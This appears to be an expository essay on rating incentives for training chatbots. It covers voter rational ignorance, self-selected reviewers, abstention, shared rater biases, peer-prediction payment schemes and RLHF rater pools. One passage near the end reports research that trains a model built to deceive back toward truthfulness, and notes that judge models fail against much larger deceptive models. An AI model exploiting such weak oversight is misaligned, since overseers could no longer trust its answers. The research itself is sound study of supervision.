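The left side is the marginal cost of accuracy. The right side is the stake times the chance that the 2n other raters tie when all of them have accuracy x. That chance falls towards zero as the pool grows, so x also falls towards zero.

(Martinelli also includes voters who always favour one side. Without them, there are extra equilibria in which everyone picks the same option without looking, and nobody is ever decisive.)

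### More raters against less care

Whether the majority stays reliable as the pool grows depends on how fast x, each rater's chance of being right minus one half, falls. With N raters, the better answer gets on average N × x votes more than half, with a standard deviation of about √N/2. The majority is reliable if this average margin is much larger than the standard deviation, that is, if 2x√N is large. If ten thousand raters are each right 51% of the time, the average margin is 100 votes, the standard deviation is 50, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. With a hundred times as many raters, x could fall to a tenth of its value and the majority would be just as reliable. If x fell by more than that, the larger pool would do worse than the smaller one.

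Martinelli proves that the outcome depends on the cost of being very slightly informed. In his result, c′(0) is the marginal cost of accuracy when starting with no information, and c″(0) is how fast that marginal cost rises at the start.

| Cost near zero accuracy | What a very large pool does |
|---|---|
| c′(0) above zero | Decides no better than a coin |
| c′(0) zero, c″(0) infinite | Decides no better than a coin |
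| c′(0) zero, c″(0) positive and finite | Is right with a fixed probability between 50% and 100% |
| Both zero | Is almost certainly right |

In the third case, the probability is Φ(k), where k solves k/φ(k) = 4 × stake/c″(0). Here Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A higher stake raises the probability, but no finite stake brings it to 100%.

Martinelli works through two cost functions, x³ and x², with the stake as the unit of money. If the stake is ten dollars, under the cubic function it costs one cent to go from 50% to 60% accuracy and $1.25 to go from 50% to certainty. The last column of the next table adds a small linear cost to the cubic function, 0.02x, or a fifth of a cent for each percentage point of accuracy. Each cell gives the chance that one rater is right, then the chance that the majority is.

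| Raters | Cost x³ | Cost x² | Cost x³ + 0.02x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58.2%, 95.3% | 53.2%, 74.2% | 56.6%, 91.0% |
| 1,001 | 53.2%, 98.0% | 51.0%, 74.2% | 51.0%, 74.5% |
| 1,000,001 | 50.15%, 99.9% | 50.03%, 74.1% | 50%, 50% |

Under the cubic cost, a million raters who know almost nothing still get the right answer almost every time. Under the quadratic cost, each voter takes less care as the number of voters grows, which cancels the benefit of having more of them, so the majority is right about 74% of the time however many people vote. One person deciding alone would do better, because their vote would settle the outcome and make it worth paying $2.50 for certainty. Under the flat charge, the majority does fairly well while the pool is small. Once there are more than about 1,600 raters, the chance of being decisive is below 0.02 even if everyone votes at random. Even a small gain in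 accuracy then costs more than it is worth, so nobody pays for any and the majority does no better than chance.

So the hopeful result depends on the first moment of attention taking almost no effort. Martinelli thinks this is reasonable for elections, because people pick up some political information in daily life whether they want to or not. He adds that if everyone gets a little information without effort, a large electorate is almost certain to choose well. Downs knew about this kind of information but doubted that voters would bother to absorb it. The same could be true of rating, since a rater has to look at the screen to click, and a glance may show that one answer is garbled.

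But many errors aren't obvious. A rater who doesn't know who the president of South Africa is can either look it up or not, and a partial search doesn't help. Nicola Persico studied this all-or-nothing case in 1999, and Martinelli points out that a large electorate then can't consist of people who each learn a tiny amount. If looking up the fact costs each rater in our earlier calculation 80 cents, none of the 1,001 will do it.

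The theory also assumes that people respond to minute differences in influence. Martinelli concedes that if voters treated a tiny influence as zero, a small departure from rationality, the electorate would make much worse choices. But he thinks voters may be just as likely to overestimate their influence and learn more than the model predicts.

Martinelli proves that when c′(0) is zero, large elections are nearly always close. That doesn't matter for a majority vote, but it does for training a chatbot, because reward scores depend on the margin. With a million raters under the cubic cost, 50.15% choose the better answer, and the fitted score gap is about 0.006. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving both answers equally often and is trained with τ = 0.1 (the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model). It would then give the better answer 51.5% of the time. If the raters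 were right 80% of the time, the gap would be 1.39 and the trained chatbot would almost always give the better answer.

### Who bothers to rate

People who review a book or press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer are usually not paid, so they need another reason to do it. One possible reason is to shift the score.

Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, start from the arithmetic of an average. If n people have already rated something, a new rating X changes the average by

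|X − current average| / (n + 1)

After a hundred ratings that average 4.5 stars, a five-star rating raises the average by 0.005 and a one-star rating lowers it by 0.035. The one-star rater, who disagrees strongly with the crowd, therefore moves the average seven times as far as the five-star rater. If people rate in order to move the average, later ratings should come disproportionately from those who disagree with it.

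To test this, Wu and Huberman collected ratings for the 4,000 best-selling titles in each of 12 Amazon categories in July 2007. Of these 48,000 books, 16,454 had at least 20 ratings. The average fell almost steadily from the first rating to the twentieth, by a total of 0.4 stars. The typical distance between a new rating and the average displayed at the time also grew, whereas it would normally shrink if ratings were independent draws. Amazon required a written review with each rating, and reviews averaged about 180 words, so rating a book took real effort.

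On the film site IMDb, people could rate a film with a click and choose whether to add a comment. Wu and Huberman compared the 50 highest-rated and the 50 lowest-rated films released after 2000. Ratings with comments were lower than the overall average for the high-rated films and higher for the low-rated ones (p < 0.001 for each). They conclude that the effort of writing a comment selects for people who disagree with the majority. The evidence for a trend over time was weaker on IMDb. Ratings with comments rose for the low-rated films (p = 0.018), but the fall for the high-rated films could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

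Both comparisons have other possible explanations. A book's first reviewers may be the author's fans, with ordinary readers arriving later, and Wu and Huberman say that late reviewers may come from a different group. The films were chosen for their extreme overall averages, so any subset of their ratings is likely to look more moderate. People also seem unlikely to write 180 words just to move an average by 0.035 stars. Influence may help explain which willing reviewers post a review, but they must have some other reason for being willing.

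*To post or not to post* (Möller-Herm, Gottschalk and Mafael, 2025) reports seven experiments that point to a motive other than influence on the result. In one, 385 people reviewed a film they had recently enjoyed. They then saw an invented average of 484 ratings, either good or bad, and could click a button to post their review on Amazon's video site, though the button only recorded the click. Frequent reviewers were more likely to post when the average contradicted their review. Infrequent reviewers were about equally likely to post either way. A single rating would have moved the average by less than 0.01 stars, whoever gave it, so influence on the average can't explain the difference between the two groups.

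In another experiment, every participant was in the minority. The researchers told randomly chosen participants that they reviewed very often compared with other Amazon customers, and told the rest that they reviewed very rarely. Willingness to post, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.31 in the first group and 3.49 in the second. A third experiment, about a bad meal at an Italian restaurant, suggests why. Frequent reviewers saw disagreement more as a chance to show who they were as reviewers, while infrequent reviewers said they were more willing to post when they agreed with the average.

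Most of these experiments measured intentions in imagined situations. Möller-Herm and colleagues also analysed 393,511 Yelp reviews of Boston restaurants and found that frequent reviewers were relatively more active where earlier ratings varied more. This is consistent with the experiments, though the data can't identify people who decided not to post. The results suggest that Wu and Huberman's contrarians are mainly habitual reviewers, who write most of the reviews on many sites.

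People with extreme opinions are also more likely to leave reviews, which makes the reviews less informative. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) found this in a study of more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Suppose 8,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users mildly prefer short answers and 2,000 strongly prefer long ones. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second press a feedback button, long answers get 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, although only 20% of users prefer them.

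Requiring some effort may still improve ratings. *Yelp ratings get better when they cost something—like time* (Fuller-Wright, 2019) describes research based on costly signalling, an idea from ecology. A chick that has eaten enough won't waste energy on begging, so loud begging is a fairly reliable sign of hunger. Similarly, requiring a little effort to rate might keep out people who click without thinking, though it can also keep out careful raters with mild opinions.

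### When a rater does better to abstain

Even if voting took no time or effort, some raters would improve the result by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995, published in final form in 1996) gives an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it's cheap. At least one voter knows whether it's cheap, and the rest think there's a 90% chance that it isn't.

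In this example, the uninformed voters should all abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters, even though they seem to have good reason to vote for the status quo. If they all voted for the status quo, one of them could be decisive only when somebody had voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know the alternative is cheap would do that. So an uninformed vote for the status quo would be a mistake whenever it mattered. If they all voted for the alternative, each of them would prefer to switch back to the status quo. If they all abstain, a single uninformed vote could matter only by cancelling the vote of a lone informed voter.

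The reasoning is the same as for the raters who noticed no error but should vote "error" anyway. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two candidates strictly prefers abstaining to voting for either. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, found an error in the proof of this result and supplied a correct one. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) extends the idea to voters who all know something but differ in expertise, and many still abstain.

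Feddersen and Pesendorfer use the swing voter's curse to explain why voters leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a constitutional amendment. The amendment came first on the ballot, so fatigue can't explain the gap, but other things might, such as indifference. Laboratory elections give a cleaner test. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), participants adjusted for the curse, though not completely, and turnout and margins of victory closely followed the theory.

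Uninformed votes can make the result much less accurate. Suppose 11 pharmacists know which of two answers gives the right dose of a drug and 1,000 other raters have no idea. The majority is always right if the others abstain, but only about 64% of the time if they vote by tossing coins.

A company could add a "can't tell" button, but the argument for pressing it applies only to raters who realize they don't know the answer and who want the same result as the experts. Paying the same fee for pressing it as for an answer would also give raters an easy way to avoid reading, while paying less would give those who can't tell a reason to guess. The company would therefore need some way to check raters' effort.

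### Which errors a bigger pool removes

Averaging works well against errors that are independent of one another. If each rating contains random noise with standard deviation s, and all the ratings share a bias b, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

Only the second term, the noise, shrinks as the pool grows. With noise of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and a shared bias of 0.3, the two terms are equal at 25 raters. Beyond that, most of the error is bias, and more ratings won't reduce the error below 0.3 points.

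A shared shortcut produces this kind of bias. Suppose the better of two answers is also the shorter one, 60% of raters read carefully and choose it 80% of the time, and the other 40% skim. If the skimmers choose at random, the better answer gets about 68% of the votes and wins easily. If they all pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the better answer gets 48%. The majority is then wrong about 66% of the time with 101 raters, 90% with 1,001 and practically always with 10,001. Martinelli's hopeful result has the same problem, because it assumes that each rater's slight knowledge points towards the truth and that mistakes are independent. Raters would gain no such knowledge from an effortless glance that made them all favour the longer answer.

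Enlarging the pool may even make a shared shortcut more common, because more raters will skim if they know that the pool is large. Hired raters probably don't know its size, in which case this effect would be small.

Averaging doesn't remove the bias from self-selection either. With a hundred times as many users, the 280 feedback votes would become 28,000, but 71% would still favour long answers, and the smaller margin of error would only make the wrong figure look more trustworthy. Habitual reviewers can also distort a comparison. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research: How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings*, argue that experienced buyers choose better products, expect more and rate more strictly, so a better product can get a lower average than a worse one.

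Changing who answers can reduce this bias. Möller-Herm and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which retailers emailed customers to ask for a review without showing them the earlier ones, and a new group of people began to post. A chatbot developer could similarly ask randomly chosen users for their opinion. In the example above, long answers would get 20% of the votes if everyone answered, and a third if everyone with strong preferences but only half of those with mild ones did.

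## Can small payments make honesty strictly best?

If raters receive a flat fee and have no influence on the result, honesty is only a weak equilibrium. Paying even slightly more for honest reports would make it strict, and in a large pool the extra payment only has to outweigh a very small gain from lying. But a company collects ratings because it doesn't know the right answers, so it can't pay for correct ones directly. Economists get around this by basing each rater's payment on how their report compares with other people's reports.

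### When one person's information is nearly redundant

In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, McLean and Postlewaite (2002) studied economies where people hold private information and getting honest reports usually conflicts with reaching an efficient outcome. They showed that this conflict becomes arbitrarily small when each person's information adds little to what the others know.

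McLean and Postlewaite's 1999 working paper of the same title explains the idea with three sellers who each own one item. The item is worth $20 to its owner if some unobserved fact is true and $4 if it is false, and a buyer values it at $3 more than the owner does in either case. Each seller has a private clue about the fact. The price should be high if the fact is true, so every seller wants it to look true. Under the paper's rule, the majority of the three reports sets the price, and a seller who disagrees with the majority gets $1 less.

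| Majority report | Seller who agrees gets | Seller who disagrees gets |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is true | $22 | $21 |
| The fact is false | $6 | $5 |

Suppose each clue is right 99% of the time, and one of three sellers has a clue that points to "false". If this seller reports "true", the lie decides the price and gains $16 when the other two disagree with each other, which happens only about 2% of the time. Usually both of the others report "false" and the liar loses $1. On average, the lie costs 64 cents. If clues are right only 90% of the time, the other two disagree more often, and the same lie gains $2.24 on average. Adding sellers makes lying unprofitable again. With 21 sellers and 90% accuracy, one report decides the price about 6 times in a million, and lying costs about 80 cents.

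McLean and Postlewaite call the underlying quantity informational size. Imagine an observer who sees everyone's reports and works out the probability of each possible state of the world. Let D be the total amount by which those probabilities change when one person lies and everyone else is honest. That person's informational size is the smallest ε for which

P(D > ε) ≤ ε

whatever the person knows and whichever lie they tell. With three sellers and 99% accuracy, a lie changes the probabilities by almost 2 in total when the other sellers disagree, and by about 0.02 otherwise. Each seller's informational size is therefore about 0.02. A person can be very well informed and still have a small informational size, as these sellers do, because the others know nearly the same thing.

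The payments work only if a person's clue also changes what they expect the others to report. If a seller expected the same reports from the others whatever the seller's own clue was, comparing reports would give the seller no reason to be honest. The 1999 paper also assumes at first that the pooled reports leave almost no doubt about the fact. It then relaxes this assumption with an example in which three people always see the same clue, which makes the fact either 30% or 70% likely. All three reports together still leave the fact uncertain, but if only one person lied, their report would differ from the other two.

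McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, drop the requirement that the pooled reports be conclusive. They start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the cost that their reports impose on others. Under it, nobody can gain more than 2M(n − 1) × D by lying, where n is the number of people and M is the most that anyone could value an outcome. Adding a reward for reports that fit the others' reports makes honesty an exact equilibrium, and this reward can be small if people's informational size is small compared with how much their beliefs about the others depend on their own information.

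McLean and Postlewaite prove that even the sum of everyone's rewards goes to zero as the group grows, despite the factor n − 1, if people's clues are independent once the true state is given. This happens because informational size then falls exponentially. Suppose raters judge whether an answer contains an error, and each is right 80% of the time. With 11 raters, the other ten tie 2.6% of the time. With 101 raters, the others tie about 1.6 times in 100 billion.

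### Paying for agreement without rewarding conformity

Paying a rater for matching another rater is the simplest comparison, but it can encourage lying. Suppose 75% of raters on average prefer answer A to answer B. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so raters who prefer A expect 80% of the others to say A, while raters who prefer B expect 60% to say A. If the company pays $1 for matching one randomly chosen rater, someone who prefers B expects 40 cents for honestly reporting B and 60 cents for reporting A, so everyone reports A.

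The company can correct this by paying more for agreement on the less popular answer. It divides the dollar by each answer's average share, which gives $1/0.75 = $1.33 for agreeing on A and $1/0.25 = $4 for agreeing on B.

| Rater prefers | Expected payment for reporting A | Expected payment for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × $1.33 = $1.07 | 0.2 × $4 = $0.80 |
| B | 0.6 × $1.33 = $0.80 | 0.4 × $4 = $1.60 |

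Honesty is now strictly best for both kinds of rater if the others are honest. Each expects their own answer to be more common than it is on average, which is what the payment rewards. The company doesn't need to know the shares precisely, because honesty remains best as long as agreement on B pays between 1.5 and 4 times as much as agreement on A. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known scheme of this type, the "Peer Truth Serum".

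The payments can be much smaller than this. A rater who prefers A gives up 27 cents by lying, and one who prefers B gives up 80 cents. If the aggregation rule lets a rater gain at most 3 cents by lying, the company can multiply all the payments by a little over 0.11, so that agreeing on A pays about 15 cents and agreeing on B about 45 cents. A rater who lies then gives up at least as much in payments as they could gain through the aggregation rule.

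### What honesty costs in total

At this scale, an honest rater earns about 13.5 cents per question on average, so 1,000 raters cost $135. If the gain from lying falls in proportion to 1/n, it is 0.3 cents with 10,000 raters. Each rater then needs only 1.35 cents, and the total is still $135. In general, if a rater can gain at most G/n by lying, the total is

n × 1.2 × (G/n) / 0.267 = 4.5 × G

where 1.2 is the average payment to an honest rater before scaling and 0.267 is the smallest loss from lying. The size of the pool cancels out.

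Under some rules, the total payment grows without limit as the number of raters increases. When the gain from lying falls only as 1/√n, as it can in an evenly split vote, the total rises from $135 for 1,000 raters to $427 for 10,000 and about $4,300 for a million. In McLean and Postlewaite's setting, the gain falls faster than 1/n, so the total shrinks. A company can also fund the payments by cutting the fixed fee. If it cuts the fee by 13.5 cents, honest raters earn the same on average as before, but they would now lose money by lying.

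These small payments don't cover the effort of reading. A rater who reports A every time without looking matches another rater 75% of the time and earns 0.75 × $1.33 = $1 before scaling. Reporting B every time also earns $1, while reading and reporting honestly earns $1.20. With the scaled payments, reading adds only about 2 cents to a rater's earnings. If reading takes 80 cents' worth of the rater's time, as in the earlier calculation, the multiplier has to be 4 instead of 0.11. Each rater then earns $4.80 on average. Unlike the payment needed for honesty alone, this amount doesn't fall as the pool grows, so the total is $4,800 for 1,000 raters and $48,000 for 10,000.

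The company could subtract from each payment the $4 that a rater can earn without looking. It would then pay only 80 cents on average, but a rater would owe it $4 whenever their report didn't match. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, rule out negative payments because most online forums can't punish the people who post on them.

### Where the payment amounts come from

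The example assumed the company knows how popular each answer is. Economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to set the payments. These differ mainly in what the company must know and what it needs a lot of.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in 2005. It treats a report as a forecast of another rater's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. In the example, a report of A becomes a forecast of "80% A" and a report of B becomes "60% A". The company scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest expected score when the forecast matches their beliefs. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. Under this rule, a rater who prefers A expects a score of −0.50 for honesty and −0.59 for lying. For a rater who prefers B, the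 scores are −0.67 and −0.78. Adding a constant makes the payments positive. The method works with a single question and as few as two raters, but the company must know the 80% and the 60% in advance.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets this information from the raters. They give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. As Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, explain, the score for the answer is

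ln(actual share of the rater's answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second term penalises inaccurate predictions. If 50% of raters give an answer and the average prediction was 25%, the answer is "surprisingly common" and scores 0.69. If the average prediction was 75%, it scores −0.41.

In the example, a rater who prefers B expects 40% of the others to say B. This rater also expects most of the others to prefer A and therefore to predict only 20% for B, so the average prediction should be about 26%. Raters who prefer B thus expect it to be more common than predicted, and the same reasoning holds for A. The raters' scores add up to zero, so the scheme costs nothing beyond their ordinary fees. But it needs many raters per question, so that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. Carvalho and Larson call this "by far" their most stringent assumption.

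Neither method asks how much effort went into the opinion. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, let raters choose their effort and have each of them judge several items. A rater's reward for an item is

1 if they agree with another rater, otherwise 0 − how often the two would agree by chance

The company estimates how often two raters would agree by chance from how often each gives each answer on other items. If both raters call every image clean, they always agree, but they earn nothing because their estimated chance agreement is also 100%.

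Suppose the left and right answers are equally likely to be better. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so the reward is the difference, 0.18. A rater who skims and is right 60% of the time agrees with a careful one on 56% of pairs and earns 0.06. If the reward is multiplied by $6.67, spending three more minutes to rate carefully earns an extra 80 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. Their scheme needs only a few raters per item, but it handles only questions with two possible answers.

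Kamble and colleagues' 2015 scheme allows more than two answers. The company measures how often two raters agree on each answer across many similar questions, then divides the payment for agreeing on that answer by the square root of that frequency. In the example, two randomly chosen raters both say A 60% of the time and both say B 10% of the time, so agreement on A pays 1/√0.6 = 1.29 and agreement on B pays 1/√0.1 = 3.16. Raters who prefer A expect 1.03 for honesty and 0.63 for lying, while those who prefer B expect 1.26 for honesty and 0.77 for lying.

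The square root makes this work for any number of answers. Let f(y) be the chance that two raters both hold opinion y, and f(y, z) the chance that one holds y and the other z. For a rater who holds y, the expected payments from honesty and from reporting z are in the ratio

√f(y) to f(y, z)/√f(z)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that f(y, z)² is at most f(y) × f(z), so lying can never pay more.

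| Scheme | Extra report from raters | What the company must know | What it needs a lot of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | None | How each opinion changes a rater's expectations | Nothing |
| Prelec | Predicted shares | Nothing about opinions | Raters per question |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | None | Very little | Several items per rater |
| Kamble and colleagues | None | Nothing about opinions | Similar questions |

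Only Prelec's scheme needs a large pool of raters. The other schemes benefit from one mainly because it reduces the gain from lying that their payments have to outweigh.

### What if everyone gives the same answer?

Under all these guarantees, honesty is best if the other raters are honest, but raters might settle on another strategy. With fixed payments of $1.33 and $4, raters who all report B every time earn $4 each without reading anything, compared with $1.20 for honesty. Jurca and Faltings report that if a scheme has an honest equilibrium and compares a yes-or-no report with a single other report, it always has a lying equilibrium that pays more.

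The later schemes reduce the reward for such uniform answers. If everyone says A under the square-root rule, two raters always agree on A, and the payment falls to $1, compared with $1.09 for honesty. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the payment falls to zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honest rating with full effort is essentially the only equilibrium in their model if there is any chance that a trusted, reasonably accurate rater judges each item.

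Jurca and Faltings instead compare each report with at least four others and pay the most when all but one of the reports match. They developed this method for reviews of products and services, where even good sellers sometimes disappoint a customer, so complete agreement is suspicious. In their example, 80% of plumbers are good and satisfy 90% of customers, while bad plumbers satisfy 15%. They use a computer to search for suitable payments, but a simpler scheme shows why the idea works. It pays $12 for reporting "satisfied" if exactly three of the four other reports are "satisfied", and $10 for reporting "dissatisfied" if exactly three are "dissatisfied". If all five reports are the same, nobody is paid. A satisfied customer can expect $3.36 for honesty and $0.18 for lying, while a dissatisfied customer can expect $2.52 for honesty and $1.21 for lying.

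A more organised group could still beat this simple scheme. If five customers agree that four will say "satisfied" and one will say "dissatisfied", each of the four gets $12 and can share it with the fifth. Jurca and Faltings therefore distinguish cases by how many people collude, whether they can coordinate on different reports, and whether they can pay one another. Each case requires different payments, and no scheme works if one person controls every account.

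Here a large pool does protect the company, because it can choose the comparison rater at random. Suppose a share c of raters agree to report B every time, and the company pays the original $1.33 and $4. Each of them expects to earn 4c + (1 − c) = 1 + 3c dollars, compared with $1.20 if everyone is honest. The agreement earns them more only if more than about 7% of the pool joins, which is 3 or 4 people out of 50 but 667 out of 10,000.

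Raters can still coordinate without talking. Suppose everyone picks the longer of two answers. They always agree, and since the longer answer is equally often on the left and on the right, chance agreement is only 50%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula then pays them 0.5 without any reading, nearly three times the 0.18 that careful raters earn. Their theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a rater who makes no effort guesses at random. Adding a few trusted raters wouldn't fix this. If length is unrelated to quality and everyone else picks the longer answer, about 74% of the comparisons would have to be with trusted raters before careful reading paid better, even ignoring the time spent reading.

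Peer prediction can't distinguish careful judgment from a shortcut that raters share. The payments encourage raters who start out careful and honest to stay that way, but they also reward raters who start out with the shortcut for keeping it. To tell the two apart, a developer needs something besides the raters' agreement with each other, such as questions with known answers.

### Raters with different tastes

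Comparing reports works when one rater's opinion is evidence about another's. Kamble and colleagues give the example of asking customers whether a handyman arrived on time. The answer doesn't depend on the customer's personality, so each customer's experience helps predict what others will report. Whether someone liked a film may be much less useful for predicting other viewers' opinions, because one viewer loves action films and another dramas.

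The incentive can vanish. Suppose everyone knows that exactly 75% of raters prefer A because of settled tastes. A rater who prefers B then expects 75% of the others to say A, just as a rater who prefers A does. With payments of $1.33 and $4, both reports earn $1 on average, so honesty is no better than lying. If the company wrongly thinks that A's share is 70% and sets the payments accordingly, reporting A earns $1.07 on average and reporting B earns 83 cents, so everyone earns more by reporting A.

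Kamble and colleagues suggest sorting people into similar groups with preliminary questions, such as which kinds of film they like, and comparing them only within their group. This helps unless a group is so uniform that its members can predict each other's answers.

For chatbots, the payments are least reliable when developers want to learn how raters disagree, and so most need honest minority views. Raters who judge whether an answer contains a factual error are like the handyman's customers, but raters who judge how a chatbot should discuss abortion may be like the film fans.

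### Payments for comparing answers

In RLHF, raters compare many different pairs of answers. The schemes that learn from many questions assume that the questions are similar and unrelated, but these comparisons are related. If A beats B and B beats C, A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to set the payments.

Suppose Ann compares answers A and B and chooses A. The company then looks at how Ben compared a third answer, C, with B, and how Cara compared C with A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ann therefore gets a bonus of 2 if Ben preferred C to B and a penalty of 2 if Cara preferred C to A. If both happen, or neither does, her net payment is zero. If Ann had chosen B, the bonus and the penalty would have been swapped.

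Suppose all rankings of the three answers are initially equally likely, and each rater judges each pair correctly 80% of the time. If Ann prefers A to B, Ben has a 56% chance of preferring C to B, and Cara has a 44% chance of preferring C to A. On average, an honest report from Ann then earns 2 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.24 units, a lie loses 0.24, and a coin toss earns nothing. With the unit set at 6.25 cents, lying earns 3 cents less than honesty, which cancels the gain from lying in the earlier example.

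Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under a broad class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think. That one pays the same, because reversing every report doesn't change which reports agree. Each rater judges only one pair, but the company must collect judgments on all the linked pairs. Adding these to an existing set of comparisons makes the set at most six times larger.

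To test the payments, Chen and colleagues used rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 249 people chosen for their fairly similar tastes. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive average payment for their actual answers, compared with about 50% for random answers. The payments favoured real opinions even though the data didn't fit the model perfectly. But the people ranked the sushi without being offered these payments, so the test doesn't show whether the payments would have changed their behaviour.

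The model leaves out effort and any outside reason to influence the ranking. It also assumes that raters are similar, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable for judging the quality of a chatbot's answers but not for polarised political questions. Picking the longer answer is again a problem. If A is longer than B, C has a two-thirds chance of being longer than B but only a one-third chance of being longer than A. Raters who all go by length therefore earn 0.67 on average, compared with 0.24 for honest judgement. The payment in effect rewards raters when their choices fit together into one ranking, as choices based on length always do.

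Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, found that paying for plain agreement can be enough when raters compare items. Raters in their scheme rank several items, and the company pays them according to how many pairs they order the same way as another rater. Plain agreement failed in the earlier example because everyone knew A was the popular answer. If neither answer is the favourite before anyone reads them, a rater who prefers B might expect 60% of the others to prefer B too, and honesty earns 60 cents on the dollar instead of 40.

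The theorem assumes that items are interchangeable before raters look at them, and that each rater is more likely to order a pair correctly than incorrectly. Raters can differ in accuracy, which *Carrot and Stick* doesn't allow. Honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance as lying of earning any given amount or more, so even raters who dislike risk have no reason to lie. Items are no longer interchangeable if raters recognise a kind of answer that most people dislike, such as a refusal. A rater who thinks a refusal is the better answer may then earn more by siding with the expected majority.

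### Language models as raters

In 2026, researchers applied peer prediction to language models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before)

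Suppose the expert gives a 20% chance that model A will name Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, and raises it to 60% after reading model B's answer. If A does name him, B scores ln 3, or 1.10. If B's answer had been misleading and lowered the estimate to 10%, B would have scored −0.69. The scores serve as a training reward, in place of the money in the human schemes.

Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert was an ordinary model with only 0.135 billion parameters. They also compared peer prediction with asking a model to judge answers directly. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times.

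An answer that repeats a common mistake helps predict other answers with the same mistake, so the scores could reward popular mistakes. Qiu and colleagues reply that a better-informed model can also help the expert predict where others will go wrong, as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the usual mistakes. A less informed model can't help the expert predict correct answers in this way. Their theorem, though, defines honesty as giving one's own answer, which may be wrong.

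They prove that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if all the models share the same starting beliefs. For models with different beliefs, they prove a weaker result, in which nobody can expect to gain more than ε by deviating. It holds with probability 1 − δ if there are at least

(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + number of possible answers/δ)

answering models and at least as many experts, where K measures how much the models' beliefs vary. With K = 5, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,900 of each. The training experiment used four copies of one model to produce the answers, so the case for using the method in practice rests on the measured results more than on this theorem.

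## Does one rater in fact have negligible influence on a trained model?

The argument so far has mostly assumed a large pool of raters who each submit one report. Real raters submit dozens or hundreds, so a rater's influence on a trained model is the combined effect of all their reports. The size of that effect depends on how many other people rated the same kind of thing.

### How many people do the rating?

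In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people.

Newer rater pools have more people. Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset from paid annotators in five countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Nvidia built with two labelling contractors. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can type a question, read the answers of two unnamed chatbots and vote.

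| Pool | Raters | Comparisons | Ratings per item | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1 | 1,473 (mean) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | roughly 20 to 30 (mean) |
| compar:IA | unknown, from over 300,000 visitors | over 250,000 | 1 | unknown |

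A large number of comparisons can make a pool of raters look larger than it is. Suppose raters disagree about how cautious a chatbot should sound, and each of them favours the same style every time. The pool then contains only one opinion about caution per person, however many comparisons they make. If opinion is evenly split, one of 40 contractors has about a one in eight chance of being decisive, and one of 115 has about a one in thirteen chance.

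In HH-RLHF and PRISM, one person judged each item, so that person alone determined its label. Other raters dilute that judgement only if they rated similar prompts. Nvidia's dataset has several ratings per item. When cleaning the data, Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree best, so a lone dissenter among five has no effect. But any one annotator can keep a comparison out of the dataset by saying that neither answer is valid.

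### Who supplies most of the ratings?

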